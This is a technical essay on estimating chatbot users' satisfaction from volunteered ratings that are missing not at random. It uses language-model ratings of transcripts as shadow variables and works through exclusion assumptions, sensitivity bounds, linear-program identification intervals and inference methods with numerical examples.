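In some settings, a good predictor of the outcome almost has to violate exclusion. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, looks at credit scoring, where a lender observes repayment only for the people it lends to. Lenders use characteristics that predict repayment to choose whom to accept, so those characteristics affect selection directly. Bücker reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger application, and found no usable shadow variable in either.

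This argument doesn't apply to ordinary feedback buttons, because chatbot users don't run a model on their own transcripts to decide whether to rate, but it does apply if the platform decides whom to ask. If an operator requests ratings mainly from users whom a model predicts to be happy, response depends on that prediction. A similar model's score is then unlikely to satisfy exclusion unless X includes the operator's prediction.

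### Whether the opinion or the evidence came first

Dell and Rambachan recommend choosing between exclusion and imputation by the direction of cause and effect. If the outcome produces the measurement, they would start from exclusion. For example, the physical process that makes a burned field look different from above should work in much the same way in another district. Mostly technical changes threaten this assumption, such as a new sensor, a different season or a change in image processing. If the measurement comes first and only forecasts the outcome, as phone records might forecast a household's consumption, they would start from imputation. Anything that changes what a given measurement implies about the outcome, such as a new policy or a change in behaviour, threatens that assumption.

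A medical example fits the first description. *Nonparametric Estimation of Path-specific Effects in Presence of Nonignorable Missing Covariates* (2024) deals with patients who don't report how much they drink and proposes alcoholic hepatitis as a shadow variable. Long-term drinking causes the disease, and laboratory results reveal the disease whether or not patients report their drinking. The assumption would still fail if a diagnosis made patients more reluctant to admit to drinking.

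Chen and colleagues put model ratings in the same category, calling them post-outcome evaluations, and argue that exclusion is plausible because the same tool scores every interaction. Using one model and one prompt removes the technical threats, but the tool may still make different errors for respondents and non-respondents, because users with the same opinion may have had different conversations. Calling the evaluation post-outcome is also questionable. The model scores the conversation after it ends, but most of what it reads came before the user's final opinion and helped cause it.

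Two causal graphs show why this matters. In the first, the user's opinion Y affects both the model's rating F and the decision to respond R. F and R are connected only through Y, so they are independent among users with the same opinion. This remains true if temperament, say, affects both the opinion and the decision to respond, because temperament affects the model's rating only through the opinion.

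In the second graph, the conversation comes before the user's opinion. Whether the chatbot resolved the user's issue affects both the model's rating and the user's opinion, and the opinion affects the decision to respond. If those are the only arrows, exclusion still holds. It fails if the user's temperament affects both the opinion and the decision to respond. Even if resolution and temperament are unrelated among users in general, they are related among users with the same opinion. A user who is dissatisfied although the chatbot resolved the issue is probably hard to please. A "good" model rating for a dissatisfied user is therefore a clue about temperament, and so about whether the user responds.

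A variable with two causes, like Y here, is called a collider. Holding it fixed creates a link between its causes. Chen, Malinsky and Bhattacharya (2023), in *Causal Inference With Outcome-Dependent Missingness And Self-Censoring*, describe the same pattern for a hypothetical sex-education programme, where some participants don't disclose whether they use condoms. Enrolment in the programme could serve as a shadow variable for condom use. But if some other trait affects both condom use and the willingness to report it, enrolment becomes related to reporting among people with the same condom use. Including that trait among the covariates solves this problem.

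So a measurement that precedes the outcome can be a valid shadow variable, but its validity depends more on the covariates in X. The same is true in the Chinese housing survey that Miao and colleagues analysed, where a home's original price is the shadow variable for its current value. Knowing the current value takes more expertise in some areas than in others, and the area also affects the value. The covariates therefore include location and travel time to the nearest business centre.

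Real transcripts mix the two graphs. In one dialogue that Chen and colleagues reproduce, a customer who can't get directions to a service centre grows angry and tells the system to fetch someone who understands. The customer is clearly dissatisfied by then, so these messages are a consequence of the opinion, as in the first graph. But they also depend on how readily the customer complains, so the politeness problem returns. An analyst could delete the angry messages and have the model judge only whether the system gave directions, but then the second graph applies, with its collider.

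Dell and Rambachan's rule seems to favour imputation when the evidence comes first, but it was designed for samples that differ by place or period. Here, the outcome itself can affect who enters the sample. If users respond because they are dissatisfied, Y affects R, and imputation fails unless the model's rating captures whatever part of the opinion drives response. The order of events can therefore weaken the case for exclusion without making imputation more believable.

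### Resolved issues and hard-to-please users

An invented example shows how badly both assumptions can fail. A service handles 100,000 conversations and resolves the issue in half of them. Half of the users are hard to please, independently of whether their issue was resolved. Only easy-going users whose issue was resolved are satisfied, so the true share of satisfied users is 25%. Hard-to-please users leave a rating 30% of the time and easy-going users 10% of the time, whether or not the issue was resolved. The model scores a conversation as good exactly when the issue was resolved.

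| Issue | User | Conversations | Human rating | Model rating | Ratings received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | Easy-going | 25,000 | Good | Good | 2,500 |
| Resolved | Hard to please | 25,000 | Bad | Good | 7,500 |
| Unresolved | Easy-going | 25,000 | Bad | Bad | 2,500 |
| Unresolved | Hard to please | 25,000 | Bad | Bad | 7,500 |

Only 2,500 of the 20,000 respondents are satisfied, so the respondents' average is 12.5%, half the true share.

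Imputation doesn't improve on this. Among the 10,000 respondents with a "good" score, 25% are satisfied, and none of those with a "bad" score are. Half of all conversations have a "good" score, so the estimate is 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5%.

Inversion uses the error pattern among respondents. The model scores all of the satisfied respondents' conversations as good, along with 7,500 of the 17,500 dissatisfied ones, or 42.9%. The estimate is

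θ = (0.50 − 0.429) / (1 − 0.429) = 0.125

All three methods give the same wrong estimate, 12.5%. They agree because resolution is unrelated to who responds, so the model scores half of the conversations as good among both respondents and non-respondents. Respondents are unusual in their temperament, which the score doesn't measure, so imputation and inversion make no correction. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that the estimate is right, even though they rest on rival assumptions.

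The exclusion assumption fails among the dissatisfied users. Those with a "good" score are all hard to please, and 30% of them respond. Those with a "bad" score include both temperaments, and 20% of them respond. As a result, the model gives a "good" score to 42.9% of dissatisfied respondents but 30.4% of dissatisfied non-respondents.

If the platform records temperament and adds it to X, the problem goes away. Half of the easy-going respondents are satisfied, and the model's score matches the human rating perfectly within this group, so inversion and imputation both give 50%. Hard-to-please users do respond, and none of those who respond are satisfied, so the analyst can conclude that no one in this group is. The two groups are the same size, so the overall share is 25%. The model is no longer needed in this example, because ratings are missing at random given temperament, and reweighting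 the human ratings also gives 25%.

Few platforms have a reliable record of temperament. They might infer it, with some errors, from a user's earlier ratings or the tone of the messages. If a platform classifies 80% of each type correctly, inversion within the two recorded groups gives estimates of 3.8% and 28.6%, or 16.2% overall. A fairly good measure of temperament therefore removes less than a third of the bias.

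### What the observed data can rule out

The observed data can refute the exclusion assumption but cannot confirm it. If it holds, the distribution of scores among non-respondents must be a weighted average of the distributions for satisfied and dissatisfied respondents. In the running example, the share of non-respondents with "good" scores must therefore be between 30% and 80%, and a share outside that range would refute the assumption.

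A model rating with more levels makes the test stricter. Suppose the rating can also be "unclear", and it is for 20% of satisfied and 20% of dissatisfied respondents. Under exclusion, any mix of satisfied and dissatisfied non-respondents would also be rated "unclear" 20% of the time. If the rate among non-respondents is 35%, exclusion fails. This could happen if non-respondents tend to leave after a message or two, because such short conversations contain little evidence of satisfaction. With covariates, the analyst can run the same check within each group.

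For satellite data, Rambachan and colleagues also suggest checking whether several measurements constructed from the same images lead to the same estimate. The equivalent here is to use several prompts. Suppose a second prompt in the running example produces "good" scores for 90% of conversations with satisfied respondents and 50% of those with dissatisfied respondents. If the overall share of "good" scores is 78%, inversion gives 0.28 / 0.40 = 70%, which matches the estimate from the first prompt. If the overall share is 74%, inversion gives 0.24 / 0.40 = 60%, and at least one of the two scores must violate exclusion.

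Neither check would detect the problem in the temperament example. The share of "good" scores among non-respondents is 50%, which is between 42.9% and 100%. Prompts that miss the same factor can agree on a wrong estimate. Here, a second prompt about resolution would also give 12.5%, even if it often got resolution wrong, as long as its mistakes were unrelated to temperament.

### Asking the people who didn't respond

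Testing the exclusion assumption directly requires human ratings from non-respondents. The platform could contact a random sample of them, obtain their ratings and compare the model's error pattern in this sample with its error pattern among the original respondents.

In the running example, a sample of 1,000 non-respondents would include about 277 dissatisfied users if exclusion holds, and the model would have scored about 30% of their conversations as good. If imputation holds instead, there would be about 492 dissatisfied users, and the model would have scored about 44% of their conversations as good. Sampling error is unlikely to hide the difference between 30% and 44%. The follow-up would also estimate the satisfied share of non-respondents without relying on either assumption. That estimate would be about 72% if exclusion holds and 51% if imputation holds.

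People who ignored the first request may also ignore the follow-up. If only the most willing of them answer, the follow-up compares two self-selected groups, and the model's errors could match in those groups but differ among people who answered neither request.

Chen, Malinsky and Bhattacharya propose a test that works even when some people don't answer. They developed it for causal studies in which the treatment serves as the shadow variable, but the central idea also applies to model ratings. Researchers offer a randomly chosen group an incentive to respond, such as entry into a lottery for gift cards. If exclusion holds, respondents with the same opinion should have the same distribution of model ratings with and without the incentive. If it fails, an incentive that changes the mix of respondents will usually change that distribution.

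Suppose in the temperament example a gift card raises the response rate to 50% among hard-to-please users and 40% among easy-going ones. The model then scores 35.7% of the dissatisfied respondents' conversations as good, compared with 42.9% without the gift card. The 7-point gap shows that the exclusion assumption fails, even though the platform has no record of temperament and many users still don't respond.

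But the test can miss a violation. If the gift card doubled both response rates, to 60% and 20%, the mix of dissatisfied respondents would stay the same and the model would again score 42.9% of their conversations as good. Chen, Malinsky and Bhattacharya rule out such coincidences by assuming that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the causal graph. They also assume that the incentive affects only whether people respond, which would be false if the gift card put users in a generous mood and changed their ratings.

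### Allowing exclusion to be slightly wrong

Exclusion is unlikely to hold exactly in any real service. In *The Measurement Revolution*, Dell and Rambachan ask researchers to defend whichever assumption they choose and to report how their conclusions change as they relax it. Chen and colleagues provide a way to relax exclusion using a single number, ρ (rho), which limits how strongly a user's chance of responding can depend on the model's score among users with the same opinion.

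The limit applies to the odds of non-response, the probability of leaving no rating divided by the probability of leaving one. Let w(y) be these odds for all users with human rating y, and let u(f, y) be the odds for those among them who also have model rating f. The relaxed assumption is

e^(−ρ) × w(y) ≤ u(f, y) ≤ e^ρ × w(y)

Setting ρ to 0 gives the exclusion assumption. In the running example, 15% of dissatisfied users respond. With ρ = 0.1, the response rate among dissatisfied users with a particular model rating could be anywhere from 13.8% to 16.3%. With ρ = 0.5, it could be anywhere from 9.7% to 22.5%. When there are covariates, the bound set by ρ applies within each group that they define.

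Chen and colleagues calculate the resulting identification interval with a pair of linear programs, but for yes-or-no ratings we can work it out by hand. With ρ = 0.1, the model's rate of "good" scores for satisfied non-respondents no longer has to be exactly 80%, but it must lie between 77.9% and 81.9%. For dissatisfied non-respondents it must lie between 27.1% and 33.2%. The overall rate for non-respondents is 66.1%, so the largest possible share of satisfied users among them is

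(0.661 − 0.271) / (0.779 − 0.271) = 0.768

Adding the 3,500 satisfied respondents gives 74.2% of all users. The other two limits, 81.9% and 33.2%, give the lower end of the interval, 65.8%.

| ρ | Odds of non-response can differ from w(y) by a factor of | Share of satisfied users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 70.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 65.8% to 74.2% |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 61.3% to 78.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 43.5% to 93.8% |
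| 0.8 | 2.23 | 3.5% to 95.5% |

The interval widens quickly and is back to the worst-case interval at ρ = 0.8, where the model's ratings no longer narrow it. A ρ of 0.8 is a modest departure compared with the threefold difference in response rates between satisfied and dissatisfied users in the same example.

If a platform only needs to know whether most of its users are satisfied, it can report the value of ρ at which its conclusion no longer holds, which here is about 0.41. The conclusion holds as long as the odds of non-response among users with the same opinion stay within a factor of about 1.5 of their overall level. Managers can then debate whether that limit is realistic.

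The observed data don't determine ρ. Chen and colleagues use simulated responses to gauge its likely size, but a platform's own users may behave differently, and a value that seems cautious can be far too small. In the temperament example, an analyst who chose ρ = 0.1 would report an interval of 6.5% to 17.2%. The interval includes the true share of 25% only when ρ is at least about 0.34.

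## How far the model's rating narrows the answer

In the running example, inversion gave a single answer because the human and model ratings both had two levels. Many services ask users to choose among three or five levels. The exclusion assumption then no longer guarantees a single answer, but it can still rule out most of the worst-case interval. Chen and colleagues give a method for computing the range of answers that remains for any number of levels, with inversion as a special case.

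### One unknown for each rating level

The platform can calculate two sets of frequencies, both as shares of all conversations:

- a(f, y) is the share in which the user left rating y and the model gave rating f.
- b(f) is the share in which the user left no rating and the model gave rating f.

The unknowns are the odds of non-response, w(y), or the number of non-respondents with opinion y for every respondent with that opinion.

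Under the exclusion assumption, these odds don't depend on the model's score. Multiplying a(f, y) by w(y) therefore gives the share of conversations in which the user had opinion y and left no rating and the model's score was f. Adding these products over all opinions has to give the total share of unrated conversations with score f, which the platform knows. This produces one equation for each level of the model rating:

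a(f, 1) × w(1) + a(f, 2) × w(2) + … + a(f, M) × w(M) = b(f)

The average over all users depends on the same unknowns. Writing a(y) for the share of conversations that received human rating y,

E[Y] = sum over y of y × a(y) × (1 + w(y))

The equations and the average are both linear in w, so finding the lowest possible average is a linear program, a standard type of problem that ordinary software solves almost instantly:

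lowest = smallest E[Y] over all w(y) ≥ 0 that satisfy every equation

highest = largest E[Y] over all w(y) ≥ 0 that satisfy every equation

Like the worst-case interval, the resulting interval is sharp, because any odds that satisfy the equations fit the observed data exactly, and mixing the solutions at the two ends gives every average in between. If the analyst discards the model's scores, only the sum of the equations remains, and the two programs return the worst-case interval.

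*Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* (2020) used linear programs for a similar purpose, to bound the average of a variable from one or two noisy proxies. Nobody observes the true variable in that setting, so the analyst must assume something about the proxy's errors. Here, respondents' judgements show how often the model's ratings are wrong, and the exclusion assumption extends those error rates to everyone else.

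That extension requires some respondents at every rating level. If the angriest users never left a rating, the platform would have no record of how the model scores their conversations. Their column of frequencies would be zero, and the programs would leave these users out.

### A three-level example

Suppose that users rate conversations 1, 2 or 3, and that 20% of all users would give a 1, 50% a 2 and 30% a 3. The true average is 2.1. Of the users with these opinions, 30%, 10% and 20% respectively leave a rating. The model gives only "good" or "bad" scores, and it scores 10% of the conversations in the lowest group as good, 30% in the middle group and 90% in the top group. With 100,000 conversations, the platform has these counts:

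| | User rated 1 | User rated 2 | User rated 3 | No user rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model rating good | 600 | 1,500 | 5,400 | 36,500 |
| Model rating bad | 5,400 | 3,500 | 600 | 46,500 |

Without the model's scores, the average could be anywhere from 1.17 to 2.83. The scores provide two equations:

600 × w(1) + 1,500 × w(2) + 5,400 × w(3) = 36,500

5,400 × w(1) + 3,500 × w(2) + 600 × w(3) = 46,500

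There are three unknowns, so many solutions remain. These are the two extremes and the truth:

| Users who left no rating | Lowest average | Truth | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have given 1 | 47,750 | 14,000 | 0 |
| Would have given 2 | 0 | 45,000 | 63,667 |
| Would have given 3 | 35,250 | 24,000 | 19,333 |
| Average over all users | 1.875 | 2.100 | 2.193 |

The interval shrinks by 81%, from 1.66 points to about 0.32, even though the model's scale has no middle rating. The worst-case upper end of 2.83 requires that every non-respondent would have given a 3. If they had, the model would have scored 90% of their conversations as good, but it scored only 44% that way.

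The remaining uncertainty comes from an exchange that the platform can't detect. If four non-respondents who would have given a 2 were replaced with three who would have given a 1 and one who would have given a 3, the expected number of "good" scores would still be 1.2, so the observed frequencies would stay the same. But the sum of the four ratings would fall from 8 to 6, which would lower the average.

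Both ends of the interval require odd behaviour from users. At the lower end, every user with a middle opinion leaves a rating, and at the upper end, every user with the lowest opinion does. An analyst who is confident that at most half of the users at each opinion level leave a rating can add w(y) ≥ 1 to the programs, which narrows the interval to 1.90–2.15. Relaxing exclusion with ρ can be handled in the same way, since it adds unknowns and inequalities but keeps the programs linear.

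### When the equations have a single solution

The frequencies a(f, y) form a matrix with a row for each model rating and a column for each human rating. If no column is a weighted sum of the others (full column rank), the equations have at most one solution. The lowest and highest averages are then equal, and the data and the exclusion assumption determine the whole distribution of missing ratings.

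For discrete ratings, full column rank is equivalent to the completeness condition in the literature on shadow variables. Bücker notes this equivalence when both variables are categorical, and adds that completeness can fail even in simple models when one of them is continuous.

A yes/no model rating can't satisfy completeness for a five-point human rating, however accurate it is, because a matrix with fewer rows than columns can't have full column rank. Li and Mu (2026), in *Semiparametric Difference-in-Differences Estimation With Missing Not at Random Data*, trace this requirement to a 2003 paper by Newey and Powell. Miao and colleagues use a three-level outcome with a yes/no shadow variable as their counterexample to identification.

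Even with enough levels, the model's rating may not distinguish all the user opinions. If a five-level model rating has the same distribution for users who would give four stars and users who would give five, the analyst can't separate these two groups. Similarly, suppose the model in the three-level example could also answer "unclear", and did so for 20% of conversations whatever the user's opinion. The matrix would have three rows, but the third would add no information about the non-respondents.

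Rating levels that barely distinguish the groups cause a different problem, which is imprecise estimates. If the model answered "unclear" for 21% of conversations in the middle group and 20% in the others, the matrix would have full column rank and the whole distribution would be identified. But the estimate would depend on that one-point difference, and with the 17,000 ratings in the example, the standard error of the estimated share of middle opinions would be about 30 percentage points.

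Bücker studies this second kind of weakness, where the conditions for identification hold but the shadow variable carries very little information about the outcome. The resulting confidence sets shrink slowly as the sample grows, whereas the intervals of Chen and colleagues don't shrink with the sample at all. An analyst with a wide interval therefore needs to know which kind it is, because more conversations would eventually narrow only the kind Bücker studies.

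Li and Mu obtain a single answer without completeness by assuming more about who responds. They study changes in household debt in China, where households whose debts have grown may avoid the question. Their shadow variable is whether a household has urban or rural registration, so it takes only two values, while the outcome is continuous. They assume the odds of non-response follow a formula with one unknown parameter for the effect of the outcome, and that parameter can be identified even from a two-valued shadow variable.

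In the three-level example, such a formula can give a wrong estimate. If the analyst assumes that the log-odds of responding change linearly with the rating, there are two equations in two unknowns. Solving them gives an estimated average of 2.00 and a response rate of about 17% at every level. The true response rates are 30%, 10% and 20%, which the formula cannot reproduce because they fall and then rise. The estimate is 0.1 too low, and the analyst cannot detect the error from the data. Imputation also gives 2.00, so here too the methods produce the same wrong answer. The interval from 1.875 to 2.193 contains the true average because it allows any pattern of response rates.

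### An exact average from an unknown distribution

If the model scores 50% of the conversations in the middle group as good, rather than 30%, the platform sees 45,500 "good" and 37,500 "bad" scores among the unrated conversations. There are still two equations for three unknowns, but the lowest and highest possible averages are both exactly 2.1.

The undetectable exchange is different this time. Two non-respondents with a middle opinion produce one "good" score on average, as do one non-respondent with the lowest opinion and one with the highest. The ratings add up to 4 in both pairs, so exchanging them changes the distribution but leaves the average alone. These three populations all fit the data:

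| Share of all users who would give | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest lowest ratings | 6.0% | 78.0% | 16.0% | 2.1 |
| Truth | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 2.1 |
| Most lowest ratings | 42.5% | 5.0% | 52.5% | 2.1 |

The data here give a company its users' average satisfaction exactly, but the share who are very dissatisfied could be anywhere from 6% to 42.5%. Because the same data can identify one quantity and not another, a company can't judge whether its transcripts and scores are good enough until it decides what to estimate.

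We can calculate the average in this example without finding the distribution by counting each unrated conversation with a "good" score as 3.25 and each one with a "bad" score as 0.75. Neither number is a possible rating, but the errors cancel within each group. For users who would give a 1, the expected value is 0.1 × 3.25 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 1. For the other two groups, it is 2 and 3. Adding the non-respondents' values to the respondents' actual ratings gives 210,000 points for 100,000 conversations, an average of 2.1.

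Li, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021) developed the general theory in *Nonparametric inference about mean functionals of nonignorable nonresponse data*. They call a set of values like 3.25 and 0.75 a solution to the representer equation. A solution assigns a number to each level of the shadow variable so that, among respondents with any given outcome, the numbers average to that outcome. If a solution exists, the average outcome is identified, even when the full distribution isn't. There may be several solutions, but they all give the same average. They also give an exact condition for identifying an average, which is weaker than completeness and involves only distributions the analyst can observe.

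Li and colleagues give an example with an outcome between 0 and 1 and a yes/no shadow variable that is "yes" with probability equal to the outcome. The share of "yes" values then equals the average outcome, so the average can be found without knowing anything about who responds. They describe two populations that have different outcome distributions and response patterns but generate the same observed data. The average outcome is one half in both, but 10% of outcomes are below 0.1 in the first population, compared with 2.8% in the second.

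The representer equation also explains why the first three-level example failed to identify the average. There, the values 3.25 and 0.75 give the middle group an expected value of 1.5 instead of 2, and no other pair works for all three groups. With a yes/no model rating, the equation has a solution only if the rate of "good" scores rises by the same amount from each human rating to the next. There is no reason to expect users' opinions and the model's ratings to follow this pattern, but a small departure from it still leaves a narrow range. If the rate for the middle group is 48% rather than 50%, the average lies between 2.078 and 2.113.

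The first example does identify a different quantity exactly. If the middle rating counts as 1.5, the average is 1.85. Few managers would ask for that average, and more generally, the quantities a model's score identifies may not be the ones anyone wants.

### Several model ratings

An operator can run many prompts on the same transcripts. If every prompt's score satisfies exclusion, each score adds equations for the same unknown odds, and the analyst keeps only the solutions that satisfy all the equations.

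Suppose that a second prompt in the first three-level example gives "good" scores to 10%, 60% and 90% of the three groups. Alone, it puts the average between 2.007 and 2.213. The first prompt's interval was 1.875 to 2.193, so the intervals overlap from 2.007 to 2.193. Solving the equations jointly instead recovers the true distribution of 20%, 50% and 30%. This works because the prompts differ only in how they score the middle group, so the difference between their overall shares of "good" scores determines that group's size. Analysts should therefore combine the equations before calculating an interval, because overlapping two finished intervals discards information.

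An analyst can combine prompts in two ways. The first way uses each prompt's own frequencies, so each yes/no prompt adds one equation to the requirement that the total number of non-respondents is right. A five-point human rating then needs at least four such prompts for a single solution. The second way treats each combination of answers as one level of a larger model rating. Three yes/no prompts have eight combinations, which is enough for five rating levels if the matrix has full column rank. This approach allows the prompts' errors to be correlated, because respondents reveal how often each combination occurs. But it requires the stronger assumption that the whole combination of answers, not just each answer separately, is unrelated to response among users with the same opinion.

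Extra prompts also make the result more sensitive to small violations of the assumptions. Suppose the second prompt rates non-respondents' conversations slightly too highly, scoring 62.7% of them as good instead of 60.2%. The equations from the two prompts still have a solution, but the estimated share of users with the lowest opinion drops from 20% to 15%. The resulting average looks exact but is wrong, even though the interval from the first prompt alone contained the true value. With more prompts, violations are more likely to leave the equations with no solution, which at least shows that one of the assumptions is wrong.

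### Covariates

If exclusion holds only among users with the same covariates, the analyst writes separate equations and solves the two linear programs for each group of such users. The lowest possible average for all users is the average of the groups' lowest values, weighted by each group's share of all conversations. The highest is calculated the same way from the groups' highest values. Response rates and the model's error pattern can both differ freely between groups.

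This flexibility requires many ratings, because every group needs enough respondents at every rating level to show how the model scores them. The Amazon chatbot received 31 thumbs up in a month, so dividing its users into ten groups would leave about three satisfied respondents in each. For covariates with many values, such as conversation length, Chen and colleagues show how to replace the separate programs with equations that hold on average, weighted by chosen functions of the covariate. Using only a few functions keeps the problem manageable but imposes fewer restrictions, which can leave a wider interval.

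A recorded fact can also serve the same purpose as the model rating. Li and Mu, for example, use one of their covariates, household registration, this way. A platform might use whether its system logged a completed refund. Moving that fact from X to F adds equations and can narrow the interval, but only if customers with the same opinion respond equally often whether or not they received a refund.

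### Estimating the interval from a sample

So far we have assumed that the frequencies are exact. Frequencies estimated from a sample contain random errors, and using them directly in the linear programs can fail badly.

In a sample, the earlier model that answers "unclear" for 20% of all conversations might show rates of 19.5%, 19.8% and 19.9% for the three groups of respondents and 20.1% for non-respondents. No mixture of the first three rates gives the fourth, so the equations have no solution, even though the exclusion assumption is true. With the response rates in the example, this happens in more than half of all samples. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the rates for respondents and non-respondents move closer together at the same pace as the errors shrink.

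In the remaining samples, random errors give the matrix full column rank, so the equations have exactly one solution. The analyst would report a single average, even though the true answer is an interval from 1.875 to 2.193, and where the average falls in that interval depends on chance. *Inference on Linear Programs via Feasibility Testing* (Budanova and Mbakop, 2026) describes both problems for linear programs in general. Even as the sample grows, the probability that the sample version has no solution may not go to zero. Its value can also jump when the inputs change slightly, so it may not approach the true value.

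Chen and colleagues repair this by allowing the equations to fail at a price. For the lower end, they solve

smallest value of E[Y] + K × (total error in the equations), with 0 ≤ w(y) ≤ K

For the upper end, the method subtracts the penalty and looks for the largest value. These programs always have a solution. When K is large enough, the penalty for breaking an equation outweighs any gain, so with exact frequencies the penalised programs return the true ends of the interval. But a needlessly large K magnifies the sampling errors. The method therefore tries increasing values of K from a list and stops at the first that gives a solution that nearly satisfies the equations and can nearly be proved the best. With K chosen this way, the error in each end falls in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, the usual rate for an average.

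K also limits the odds of non-response, so a low response rate requires a large K. With K = 10, the response rate can be no lower than about 9%. If only 1% of the users at some level respond, K must be at least 99.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

The platform also needs margins of error for the two ends. A common way to get them is the bootstrap. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results approximates the sampling error.

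The bootstrap works when the estimate responds smoothly to small changes in the data. The end of an identification interval is the smallest or largest value over many candidate populations, and it can have a kink where several candidates tie. In the second three-level example, all the candidates tie because every population that fits the data has the same average. Sampling error breaks the tie, and the lower program then returns whichever candidate happens to have the lowest estimated average. The estimate therefore tends to be too low, and its errors aren't normally distributed. The bootstrap resamples from data in which chance has already broken the tie, so it estimates the size of this bias incorrectly.

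*Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* (2014) proves that, in a broad class of problems with kinks, the standard bootstrap fails whenever the estimate's large-sample distribution isn't Gaussian. Cho and Russell (2018), in *Simple Inference on Functionals of Set-Identified Parameters Defined by Linear Moments*, give conditions under which bootstrapping a linear program does produce valid intervals. According to Budanova and Mbakop, their procedure adds small random perturbations to the programs to remove the kinks, which makes the intervals wider than necessary.

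Chen and colleagues use subsampling instead. They draw many samples much smaller than the original, recalculate the end of the interval in each, and rescale the spread to the full sample size. The error in an estimate from a million conversations is negligible compared with the error in one from a subsample of 5,000. The full sample can therefore stand in for the true population, and the tie can break differently in each subsample. To cover the whole identification interval 95% of the time, the analyst calculates a 97.5% confidence bound for each end.

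### A simulation with six rating levels

Chen and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated users who rate from 1 to 6. For ratings 1 to 6, in order, the response rates are 90%, 60%, 25%, 20%, 55% and 90%, so users with extreme opinions respond most. The model's rating is yes or no, and its "yes" rates, in the same order, are 5%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 70%. The true average is 3.900, and the identification interval runs from 3.893 to 4.132.

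The true average is almost at the lower end of the range. The "yes" rate rises by 15 points at each step from 1 to 5, but by only 5 points from 5 to 6. If the last step were also 15 points, the average would be exactly identified. Since it isn't, the average depends on one unknown, how many non-respondents would have given a 6. The lower end is the average if there were none, and there are very few, since 90% of users with that opinion respond.

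The even steps also create a tie among many populations at the lower end, which makes this a demanding test of the margins of error. In samples of 50,000 to a million, Chen and colleagues calculated one-sided bounds that should be correct 90% of the time. For the lower end, the ordinary bootstrap's upper bound was correct only 82% of the time, and its lower bound 95%. Both subsampling bounds were correct close to 90% of the time. Each figure comes from 300 repetitions, so chance would explain a deviation of two or three points from 90%, but not the bootstrap upper bound's eight-point shortfall.

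A platform that reports an interval uses the lower bound for the lower end, where the bootstrap was too cautious in this simulation. The bootstrap's overconfidence would matter to someone making the opposite claim, that the data are consistent with an average as low as some stated value.

The estimator's error also shrank at the rate the theory predicts, and it selected the correct K of 10 in 82% of samples of 500 and in all samples of 10,000. But at every level, at least a fifth of the simulated users respond. The simulation therefore doesn't cover chatbots where fewer than 1% of conversations receive a rating, which would need a much larger K and have far fewer ratings per conversation.

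Sampling error matters little in the first three-level example. With 100,000 conversations and 17,000 ratings, the standard error of the upper end is less than 0.01, while the interval is 0.32 wide. Sampling error matters more when ratings are scarce or the interval is narrow enough to support a close decision.

Under the theory behind subsampling, coverage approaches its target for each fixed population as the sample grows. But the sample size needed can depend on the population, and an analyst doesn't know which population produced the data. Budanova and Mbakop point out that Chen and colleagues don't establish the stronger, uniform guarantee, under which a single sample size is enough for a whole class of populations. Budanova and Mbakop achieve such a guarantee when the unknowns have known bounds, as probabilities do. Their method requires solving a difficult, nonconvex optimisation problem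 for every bootstrap draw, and they present it mainly as proof that the guarantee is possible.

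## What the model's accuracy contributes

How much a model's agreement with users matters depends on how a company uses the model's ratings of its conversations. If the company reports them in place of human ratings, the result is only as good as the model. If it also has human ratings for a random sample of conversations, a poor model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If it has only the ratings that users volunteered and relies on the exclusion assumption, an inaccurate model can still give a valid answer, but accuracy affects how wide a range the answer covers and how much a small failure of the assumption can distort it.

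### Replacing human ratings with model ratings

Suppose 5% of a service's conversations are bad, and a model correctly rates 90% of the bad ones and 90% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 conversations, the model rates 45 of the 50 bad ones as bad, along with 95 of the 950 good ones. It therefore rates 14% of conversations as bad, almost three times the true share. If the true share fell by half, to 2.5%, the model would still rate 12% as bad.

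A model that scored every conversation as good would be right 95% of the time. It would be more accurate than the first model, but its count of bad conversations would be zero however many there were.

Accuracy determines how many mistakes the model makes, but not their direction. The error in the raw model average is the share of all conversations that are bad but scored as good, minus the share that are good but scored as bad. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that with 90% agreement this error can be as large as 10 percentage points in either direction, provided there are enough good and bad cases. In the example, the raw average is 9 points too low, because 9.5% of all conversations are good but scored as bad and 0.5% are bad but scored as good.

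Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes a common way to justify replacing human ratings with a model's. A team compares the model with human experts on a convenience sample, checks that agreement passes some threshold, and then relies on the model alone. In the example, the team would find 90% agreement and report 14%, even though the human ratings it had set aside could have corrected that figure.

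### The correction formula and J

The correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of truly good conversations that the model scores as good, and specificity is the share of truly bad ones that it scores as bad. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests:

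true share of good = (share of "good" scores + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example above, the model scores 86% of conversations as good, so the formula gives (0.86 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 95%, which is correct. Inversion, which gave 70% in the running example, is the same calculation with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7.

The denominator is J, also called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model whose scores are unrelated to users' opinions, including one that scores everything as good. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends judging models by the average of sensitivity and specificity, which equals (1 + J)/2 and so ranks them in the same order as J. The best model that Hong and colleagues tested had a J of about 0.51, close to the 0.5 in the running example.

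Rearranging the formula shows what the raw model average measures:

share of "good" scores = J × true share of good + (1 − specificity)

If the true share rises by 10 points in the running example, the raw average rises by only 5. The raw average is correct only when the true share is 60%. It is too high when the true share is below 60% and too low when the true share is above it, a pattern that Lee and colleagues point out for judges in general.

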